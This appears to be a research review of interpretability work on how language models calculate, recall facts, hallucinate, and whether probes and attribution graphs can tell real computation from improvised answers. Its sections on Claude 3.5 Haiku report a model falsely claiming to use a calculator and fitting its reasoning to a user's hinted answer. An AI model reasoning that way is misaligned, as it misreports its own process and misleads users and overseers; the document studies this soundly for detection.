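A model that adds by applying a bundle of rules is computing if its answer depends on those rules. The rules use quantities that determine the answer. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, whereas a Swedish-sounding name only makes a Swedish birthplace more likely. Even the school method relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. But a user who learns that a model computed one sum still doesn't know how far its method extends.

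GPT-J's mistakes also look like failed calculations. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. A model that was guessing would be unlikely to get the last digit right so often. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected missed carries, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the sum needed a carry. The errors seem to come from how the model turns the helix into an answer, because numbers 10 away from the right one also receive high scores.

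### Correct digits behind wrong answers

If a model makes its mistake late in the calculation, its activations might still contain the correct result. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* using Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They had it add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the probes predicted only the first digit of the total, where most of the errors occurred.

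One of their probes assumes that digits lie on a circle. It takes two weighted sums of the activation x, treats them as coordinates and converts the angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

In the last few layers, this probe was about 92% accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write. Two more flexible probes did no better, and a probe that fitted the digits to a straight line did badly. These results are consistent with the circular arrangement of numbers Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models.

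Sun and colleagues then trained the same kinds of probe to predict the correct digit instead. The probes were again more than 90% accurate, although the model's digit was wrong in half of the 800 examples. A probe that only read the model's output would have scored about 50%. The probes must have found the correct digit in at least about 80% of the sums the model got wrong, even if they made no mistakes on the rest.

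The probes might have done the addition themselves, since the activations also contain the operands. Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the operands' digits at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Yet probes could predict the correct total only from much deeper layers, so having the operands available was not enough. The probes are therefore unlikely to have done all of the addition, but they may have done some of it. Sun and colleagues think the activations probably hold partial, noisy information about the total, which the probes learn to refine. The results therefore don't establish that the model had the right answer and wrote something else.

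The researchers also built detectors that predict whether the model's first digit will be wrong, for instance by comparing the digit it seems about to write with the digit that seems correct. Most were more than 90% accurate, against 50% by chance. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate, without further training, when tested on the steps of addition-only word problems, which the model had to write as equations.

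The model usually could not fix an error even after it was detected. On 685 such steps, one detector flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct results. The researchers told the model that each flagged step looked wrong and had it try again. With the best wording, it corrected 11.8% of the errors, or about 21. With most wordings, it left all 22 correct results unchanged.

These detectors learned only from labels for right and wrong, but the partial information about the correct total suggests that many of Gemma's wrong answers were miscalculations rather than guesses.

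### Checking a sum by matching its digits

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check sums. They wrote short word problems with solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked the models whether each solution was valid. In some versions, they changed one of the two totals to a wrong number, such as 16.

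The models could often spot these errors. The weakest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, correctly judged both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart in about 60% of pairs, while a version trained for mathematics did so in about 99%. But when the researchers changed both totals to 16, all four models had great difficulty, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell to 12%. All four could do the addition itself, and gave the right result for every sum when they had to complete the equation.

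Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to what they call consistency heads, which are attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond strongly when the digits of the two totals match. If both totals are 16, for example, the model tends to approve the solution. The researchers took the activations of six such heads from a solution with mismatched totals and inserted them while the model judged a solution whose totals were wrong but matched. This changed the model's verdicts substantially.

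The model works out the correct total, but too late to use it in the check. A linear probe could read the total only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the activation from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The information was therefore enough to expose the error once the earlier layers could use it.

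The verdict is a shortcut answer by this report's definitions, even though the model can compute the sum. A model may approve its own working only because the same number appears twice.

Larger models may check sums differently, but the closest evidence comes from trivia. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to verify its own trivia answers, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. The trivia answers contained no second total to compare, so the result doesn't show whether a model of that size would redo a sum before approving it.

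## What recalling a fact looks like inside a model

To complete the sentence "Beats Music is owned by", a model needs to have learned the link between two companies in training, because it can't work out the answer from the prompt. Researchers have traced how models retrieve such links, and have found features that respond to whether a name is familiar. These findings help distinguish recalled answers from guesses, but are much less useful for determining whether an answer is true.

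### From a name to a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J as three steps:

1. MLPs in the early layers enrich the subject. They add information about Beats Music to the activation at the last token of its name.
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
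3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject.

To check the first step, the researchers converted the subject's activation into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does when it predicts the next token. For Iron Man, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the output of the early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

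They tested the other two steps by blocking attention. A head's weight on an earlier token comes from a softmax, so setting that token's score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero, and no information passes directly. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered that probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and the subject's information afterwards.

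Besides copying information, the heads select one attribute out of many. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, attention in at least one layer pushed the last token towards the eventual answer more than towards any other word. In the subject's own activation, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens.

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Their GPT-2 sample appears to be the set of 1,209 prompts that Saynova and colleagues later re-examined, so some of what Geva and colleagues describe may be shortcuts rather than recall.

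### Backup routes and changing facts

Later work keeps this outline but finds the process less tidy. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a subject before the model could answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's activation through a few layers and filled the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it did not need the layers they skipped.

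No single layer seems to hold a fact. Across 2,000 prompts per model, the average path had about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial embedding as one. A third of Llama's paths and more than three quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. For about 80% of the facts, the researchers also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer, but they could not tell whether the models use these backups in normal operation.

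A model's representation of which fact a question asks for is also separate from its representation of the fact. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B which continent various countries are in. They isolated a direction in the model's activations that distinguished, for example, a question about Kenya from one about China, and removed the part of that direction that represented the continents. Reversing the model's position along this direction changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers, which suggests that the direction helps control what the model retrieves. The evidence is narrow, since all the questions were about continents, and a Llama model had no sustained range of layers where such a change had an effect.

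Some facts also depend on a date, such as who led a country in 2010. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes by which the year affects the answer in four open models.

One route adjusts the subject's activation to suit the year, and the other carries the year directly to the last token. The model uses both for most queries, and *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* reports that their contributions are additive. This is consistent with *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises recent research as showing that several mechanisms jointly produce the recalled fact.

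Information also moves from the subject to the answer in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that, in one such model, the information stayed at the subject's tokens for most of the network and moved to the masked position at around layers 25 to 28.

### Features for known and unknown names

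The three-step account does not cover what happens when a model has nothing stored about the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond differently depending on whether the model has stored facts about a subject. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

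They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active for the film "12 Angry Men" and another for the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

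To find out whether these features affect what the model writes, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

new activation = old activation + α × feature direction

Boosting the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model refuse to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, though in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. These boosts were large, about twice the usual size of the activation, and had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

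The features that track whether a name is familiar also seem to help control recall. Attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if the model knew it.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how familiarity leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Without the usual chat formatting, the model guessed, completing "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

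The attribution graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to chat formatting activate them, so the model tends to refuse by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect.

A familiar name reverses this default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

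The researchers tested the circuit by changing features in the model. When they switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, chess in one case. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the other changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

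### A familiar name with an unknown detail

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it said it could not confidently name one.

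In the Karpathy case, some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, but more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising the name turned off the refusal, and that the model then named a plausible paper because it associated Karpathy with deep learning. The answer was improvised, but unlike "Pickleball" it drew on something the model had learned about Karpathy.

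Familiarity is easy to read from activations even in small models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied Bielik, a family of Polish language models. In a version with 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with a score of about 0.99. The study also proposed a simpler measure of familiarity, based on how widely activity is spread. This measure gave similar scores to invented names and to real but obscure ones, and it detected when the model didn't recognize a name but not when it lacked a fact.

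The Bielik models also almost never refused, so an unfamiliar name can leave a clear trace inside a model without changing its behaviour. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that refusals generally rose as names became less recognisable, but some models never refused and always supplied a confident-looking biography.

A developer could make a model refuse whenever a name seemed unfamiliar. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that this rule would withhold more answers about obscure subjects, including some that would have been correct. It would also let through errors like the one about Karpathy.

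### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues measured how much these two kinds of error differ. In their example, a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu" has recalled the fact. A model might instead write "Chicago" because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. Both answers depend on an association with Obama. If the prompt is about Brenda Johnston, whom the model has learned nothing about, the model might write "Portland", which has little to do with her.

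The researchers call an error like "Chicago" an associated hallucination and one like "Portland" an unassociated hallucination. Instead of birthplaces, they asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth in their experiments, partly because these are hard to guess from surface cues. A model is unlikely to guess a full birth date by luck, for example.

To label each error, they blocked attention from later tokens to the person's name and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

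JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the original probability distribution and Q is the distribution after blocking. The divergence between them is zero if blocking changes nothing. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The mix depended on how well known the person was. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes about popular people.

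Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Corrupting the activations at the name or the last token disrupted both to a similar degree and had less effect on unassociated errors. By layer 25 of 32, the last-token activations for different unassociated errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. This makes sense if recall adds information specific to each person, while a guess depends mostly on the wording of the prompt.

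### How well detectors catch each kind

The researchers then tested whether five signals could tell errors from correct answers. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested it on 200 of each. The AUROCs for Llama 3 8B were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
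| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal worked well on unassociated errors and badly on associated ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. The best probe still scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is too low to rely on but clearly above chance, so the activations may carry some information about truth beyond whether the model recalled something.

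Training the model to refuse ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training did not help it tell the last two groups apart. When the researchers trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

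These results are poor for detecting truth but more encouraging for identifying where an answer came from. If "Honolulu" and "Chicago" both come from stored associations, a detector of recall should treat them alike.

Whether an answer was recalled is still related to whether it is correct. Llama was right on 29% of all the prompts, but on 71% of those where its answer was labelled correct or associated, the two labels that together stand in for recall. The 71% is somewhat inflated because the labels count every correct answer as recalled. Still, it suggests that users should be considerably more confident in an answer if they learn it was recalled, though a substantial chance of error remains.

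A probe could get much of its score by detecting that a person is famous. Page views, which contain no information about the model's internal process, scored 0.87 on unassociated errors, not far below the best probe's 0.93. To show that a probe detects recall, researchers would need to compare recalled answers with guesses about equally well-known people.

### Does the labelling method decide the result?

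An obvious objection to this study is that it used attention to the name to separate the two kinds of error, so it is unsurprising that this attention differed between them.

Cheang and colleagues accept this for the attention results, but reply that they also intervened on the activations at the name and the last token, which the labelling did not involve. They report that these activations mattered for both associated errors and correct answers, and they regard this as independent confirmation.

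The reply is only partly convincing. Information about the person reaches the last token through attention, directly or via other tokens. If blocking that attention changes an answer a lot, corrupting the name's activation will usually change it too. Some of the contrast between associated and unassociated errors therefore comes from how the errors were labeled.

The similarity between associated errors and correct answers is harder to explain in this way. The labelling selected errors that depended strongly on the name, but other activations could still have clearly marked those errors as false. If they had, the probes could have learned that signal. There is therefore better evidence that these signals are weak guides to truth than that the two kinds of error come from different processes.

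An answer can also depend on a name without being recalled. Suppose a model gives Brenda Johnston's father the surname Johnston. Blocking attention to her name would remove the cue and change the answer, so the error could count as associated even though the model had stored nothing about her. By the definitions used for the origins of answers, it would be a shortcut. The associated group may include both shortcuts and false recollections, and the study does not show in what proportion.

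### Whether correct answers have stable support

Correct answers may also be a mixture. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations stay similar when the same question is asked in a different form. They varied the wording, format, surrounding context and language of 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, which gave 76,766 queries for 16 open models.

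They recorded the activation just before the first token of the answer and corrected for shifts that affected all questions alike, such as a general effect of switching language. They then measured how far each item had moved from its original position:

d = distance moved / typical distance between two different items of the same kind

stability = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the median over the kinds of variation, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. A stability of 0.5 means that rephrasing a question moved the activation as far as switching to a different question of the same kind would.

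Stability was often lower than that. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on factual questions but answered about 81% of the queries correctly. Much of the movement therefore must not have affected the answer.

The measure did predict which correct answers would stay correct when the question was presented differently. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, calculated stability from some kinds of variation and tested accuracy on another kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. In one failure they examined, a model placed the Mexican municipality of Acolman in Pakistan after the context or language changed, and its activation had shifted towards items associated with the wrong answer.

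A single correct answer can therefore have weak support, like a lucky guess. But stability does not show where an answer came from. A shortcut may give the same answer however the question is worded, and a fact the model has stored may be hard to retrieve in another language. Larger models also did not always have more stable activations. Between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, while average stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

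## Telling a real calculation from an invented one by tracing circuits

An activation records a model's state at one point, while an attribution graph maps the steps that led to that state. If the model calculated an answer, the graph should contain the intermediate quantities and a path from the question through them to the output. If the model invented the answer, that path should be missing or start somewhere else, such as at a hint from the user.

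### How researchers build the graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The network that stands in for the model's MLPs is a transcoder. It takes the same input as an MLP and tries to produce the same output, but it builds that output from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at once:

feature activity = JumpReLU(weights × residual stream)

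MLP output ≈ sum of (feature activity × that feature's output vector)

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the difference between the imitated and real outputs, and also penalises feature activity, so most features stay inactive. In the version used for Claude, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. About 235 of this version's 30 million features were active at a typical token, and its reconstruction error was about 22%.

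Errors of that size would accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token of the prompt they are studying. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, so that every token draws on earlier tokens with the same weights as in the original run. With these changes, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

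Fixing the attention patterns, along with some scaling factors, also makes influence easy to calculate. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 4, and its weight to a feature for naming Austin is 0.5. The Texas feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Austin feature's input. The researchers work backwards from the output token and calculate these contributions for everything that was active.

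Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it, and the total influence over paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and A lists the absolute strengths of the direct connections, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to one. A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. Removing the nodes and connections with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only about 20%.

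A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, then group related features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

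Because the graph describes only the stand-in model, researchers check it with causal interventions on the real one. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The graph was much worse at predicting effects many layers later. The tests are fairly lenient, since Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together and reported the layers where the change had the largest effect.

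### A square root, a made-up cosine and a borrowed answer

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to compare three pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model computed the square root of 0.64. In another, it apparently guessed the cosine of 23423 while claiming to use a calculator it didn't have. They call the square-root reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They call the cosine reasoning "bullshitting", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for making something up without regard for the truth.

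The third problem required the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. After finding the cosine, the model had to multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 combined with features for 5, which came from both the question and the model's own words about multiplying by 5, to activate features for dividing by 5 and for the result, 0.8. The model had worked out which cosine would lead to the user's answer and presented that number as the cosine, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. The true value is about 0.755 if 23423 is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.

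They tested this account by inhibiting each group of features in turn. Each time, the features further along the path became less active. Inhibiting the features for the result of 4 ÷ 5, or those for writing an 8, made the model less likely to begin with that digit. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved its response away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. When they added suggestions to the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 was 8 and ended with the correct answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself. This test requires no access to the model's internals, and it is enough to show that the cosine answer depended on the hint. The graph also shows the mechanism, a division that the written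 reasoning never mentions.

That division complicates the search for real calculations. The graph shows that the model derived 0.8 from other quantities and that the output depended on them. But dividing 4 by 5 doesn't justify any claim about the cosine of 23423, so the step was improvised. A detector that looked only for signs of arithmetic would mistake it for a real calculation. The origin of the inputs distinguishes the two cases, because the model computed the square root from the number in the question but derived the cosine from the answer the user wanted. Even if the user's 4 had been right, the model would still have fitted the cosine to it.

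### What a missing trace is worth

The verdict on the made-up cosine depends on not finding something, so the caveat that the graph could have missed a calculation matters a great deal. Suppose a model is equally likely to have computed an answer or guessed it. Suppose also that a graph reveals a real calculation in a quarter of the cases where there is one, and never shows a false one. After an empty graph, the chance that the model computed the answer is:

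(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

Finding no calculation in the graph barely changes the odds that the model guessed the cosine. This estimate uses a quarter as the detection rate, but that figure is the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, not a measured detection rate, and arithmetic is probably easier to trace than most tasks. Still, the best reasons for calling the cosine a guess come from outside the graph. The model had no calculator, and the calculation is too hard for it to do directly.

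Error nodes hide some calculations. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request, written in scrambled capitals, that Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal began.

The method also misses parts of the computation because it holds attention fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. When Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features that were active on the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which someone would need to know to tell recall from a guess. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues could trace the 4 from the hint into the answer, but could not explain why the model used the hint. They suggest that features for sycophancy,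 the tendency to agree with the user, might be involved.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to explain attention patterns through the features that produce them and add this information to attribution graphs. This addresses the gap in principle, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, still lists attention as something the standard graphs don't explain.

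The graphs also leave out inactive features, and an improvised answer may depend on a feature being off. When Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write, it probably answered because its "can't answer" features had been switched off. A standard graph of that answer would not include those features. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about familiar and unfamiliar names, which only works when they already suspect what is missing.

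Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of unfaithful reasoning are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. They leave open whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning have signatures that hold across prompts. If so, software could check for those signatures without anyone having to read each graph.

### A classifier for steps of reasoning

Researchers outside Anthropic soon began working on that question too. The company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular open models. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs.

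The most developed attempt at an automatic classifier comes from Meta and first appeared in October 2025. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV. They compare an attribution graph to the log that a programmer reads to find out where a program went wrong. CRV has four stages:

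1. Replace every MLP in the model with a transcoder. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each transcoder imitated a single layer.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step of the model's chain of thought.
3. Prune the graph, for example to the parts that account for 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise it as a fixed list of numbers.
4. Give those numbers to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which predicts whether the step is correct.

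The numbers are of three kinds. Global statistics include how many features remain after pruning, how probable the model's chosen token was and how spread out its predictions were. Node statistics describe how active and how influential the features were, and how many were active in each layer. Topological statistics describe the shape of the graph, such as how densely connected it is and whether a few nodes act as hubs. None of these statistics captures what a feature means, so the classifier can't distinguish a feature for square roots from one for sycophancy.

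Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on arithmetic expressions such as (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. For the first two, they kept a step only if a larger model and an automatic check of the expression's value agreed on whether the step was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and reviewed many of its labels by hand. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

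They compared CRV with ten other methods, including token probabilities and probes. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong steps and the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct steps a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The best of the other methods varies by row and column.

| Task | CRV, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC | CRV, false positives | Best rival, false positives |
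|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9247 | 0.7645 | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| Boolean logic | 0.7587 | 0.5881 | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.7017 | 0.6255 | 79.6% | 86.3% |

CRV did best on every task, by a wide margin in arithmetic. But its false positives matter a great deal because errors are rare. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong. In 100,000 such steps, CRV would catch 190 of the 200 errors at this threshold but also flag about 79,000 correct steps, so roughly one flag in 400 would mark an actual error.

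When Zhao and colleagues compared arithmetic expressions with the same number of operators, CRV kept its advantage at five, seven and ten operators, so differences in difficulty don't explain the arithmetic result.

The comparison with probes is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues' linear probe scored only 0.54 on arithmetic, close to chance. They trained it on the average activation over the whole step, after finding that the last token did slightly worse. Sun and colleagues, using probes at the equals sign, detected Gemma's addition errors with more than 90% accuracy. Although the two groups studied different models and different kinds of mistake, a probe placed where the model is about to write the result might have scored much higher, so the table doesn't establish that graphs contain information about errors that activations lack.

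It's also unclear how much the classifier depends on the structure of the graph. Zhao and colleagues retrained the classifier on arithmetic, leaving out one family of numbers each time. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 without the node statistics, to 0.90 without the global statistics, and to 0.91 without the topological statistics. The shape of the graph therefore mattered least, and the global statistics include two measures of the model's confidence that can be computed without a graph.

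When the researchers plotted the GSM8K steps in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. Some correct steps lay in a region with no wrong ones. A graph of this kind may therefore be more useful for confirming that a step is correct than for showing that it is wrong, which would fit the high false-positive rates.

### The signature changes with the task

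If CRV had found a general sign of bad reasoning, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. Zhao and colleagues trained it on each task separately, and then on all three together. Each column of this table gives the AUROC on one test task:

| Training data | Arithmetic | Boolean logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9247 | 0.6158 | 0.5704 |
| Boolean logic | 0.6959 | 0.7587 | 0.4437 |
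| GSM8K | 0.5511 | 0.4577 | 0.7017 |
| All three | 0.9051 | 0.6518 | 0.7062 |
| Best rival | 0.7645 | 0.5881 | 0.6255 |

The classifiers mostly failed to transfer from one type of task to another. The one trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, below the 0.63 of the best rival method, even though solving GSM8K problems involves arithmetic. Training on Boolean logic and testing on GSM8K, or the reverse, gave scores below 0.5, which means the classifiers tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Transfer succeeded only from arithmetic to Boolean logic, where the classifier slightly beat a weak rival method.

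Training on all three tasks brought the score back to 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.65 on Boolean logic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that one classifier can learn several kinds of error, which is useful to a developer who knows in advance which tasks a model will face. However, a classifier can do this by learning a separate pattern for each task, so the result is not evidence that the errors share a common signature.

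These results partly answer the question that Lindsey and colleagues left open, and they are discouraging. A graph's summary statistics carry over poorly, at least in this model. The specific features might carry over better, as Claude's addition features did when it had to work out the year of a journal, but CRV discards the information about which features were involved.

### Repairing a step

The researchers also used CRV to find and fix a mistake. Llama had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 to get 98 when it should have added the remaining 7 first. Its final answer was 105.

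CRV flagged the multiplication based on statistics that showed unusually strong activity late in the network. Zhao and colleagues traced this to one feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the point of the mistake and set that feature to zero. This time the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

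Zhao and colleagues regard these repairs as evidence that the signatures are causally involved in the errors. The multiplication feature clearly affected what the model wrote next, but that is a narrower claim. A feature in the last layer acts directly on the choice of words, so suppressing it would make the model less likely to multiply whether or not multiplication was a mistake. The repair doesn't explain why the feature was active too early. The researchers call the repair a proof of concept, not a general solution.

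The example also shows why CRV detects incorrect steps rather than improvised ones. Seven times 14 is 98, and the model may well have calculated it, but it should not have multiplied at that point. A detector of improvised answers should class the step as computed if the 98 depended on the 7 and the 14. CRV was still right to flag the step, because its labels record only whether a step is correct. A lucky guess therefore counts as a correct step in CRV's training data, and the classifier learns to classify it as correct.

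Tracing circuits also takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV is too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier and present it as a scientific instrument. They also avoided models that search and backtrack at length, which people now use for difficult problems, because such reasoning would obscure the individual steps. Other researchers trace less to save computing resources. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, traces only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

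### From wrong steps to unfaithful ones

Labels for faithfulness reflect how an answer was produced more closely than labels for correctness do. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which people had marked whole chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The unfaithful ones were mainly of two kinds. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer that was already decided, as in Claude's cosine calculation, which was driven by a hint. In a spurious chain, each step looks sensible by itself, but the steps don't connect the question to the answer.

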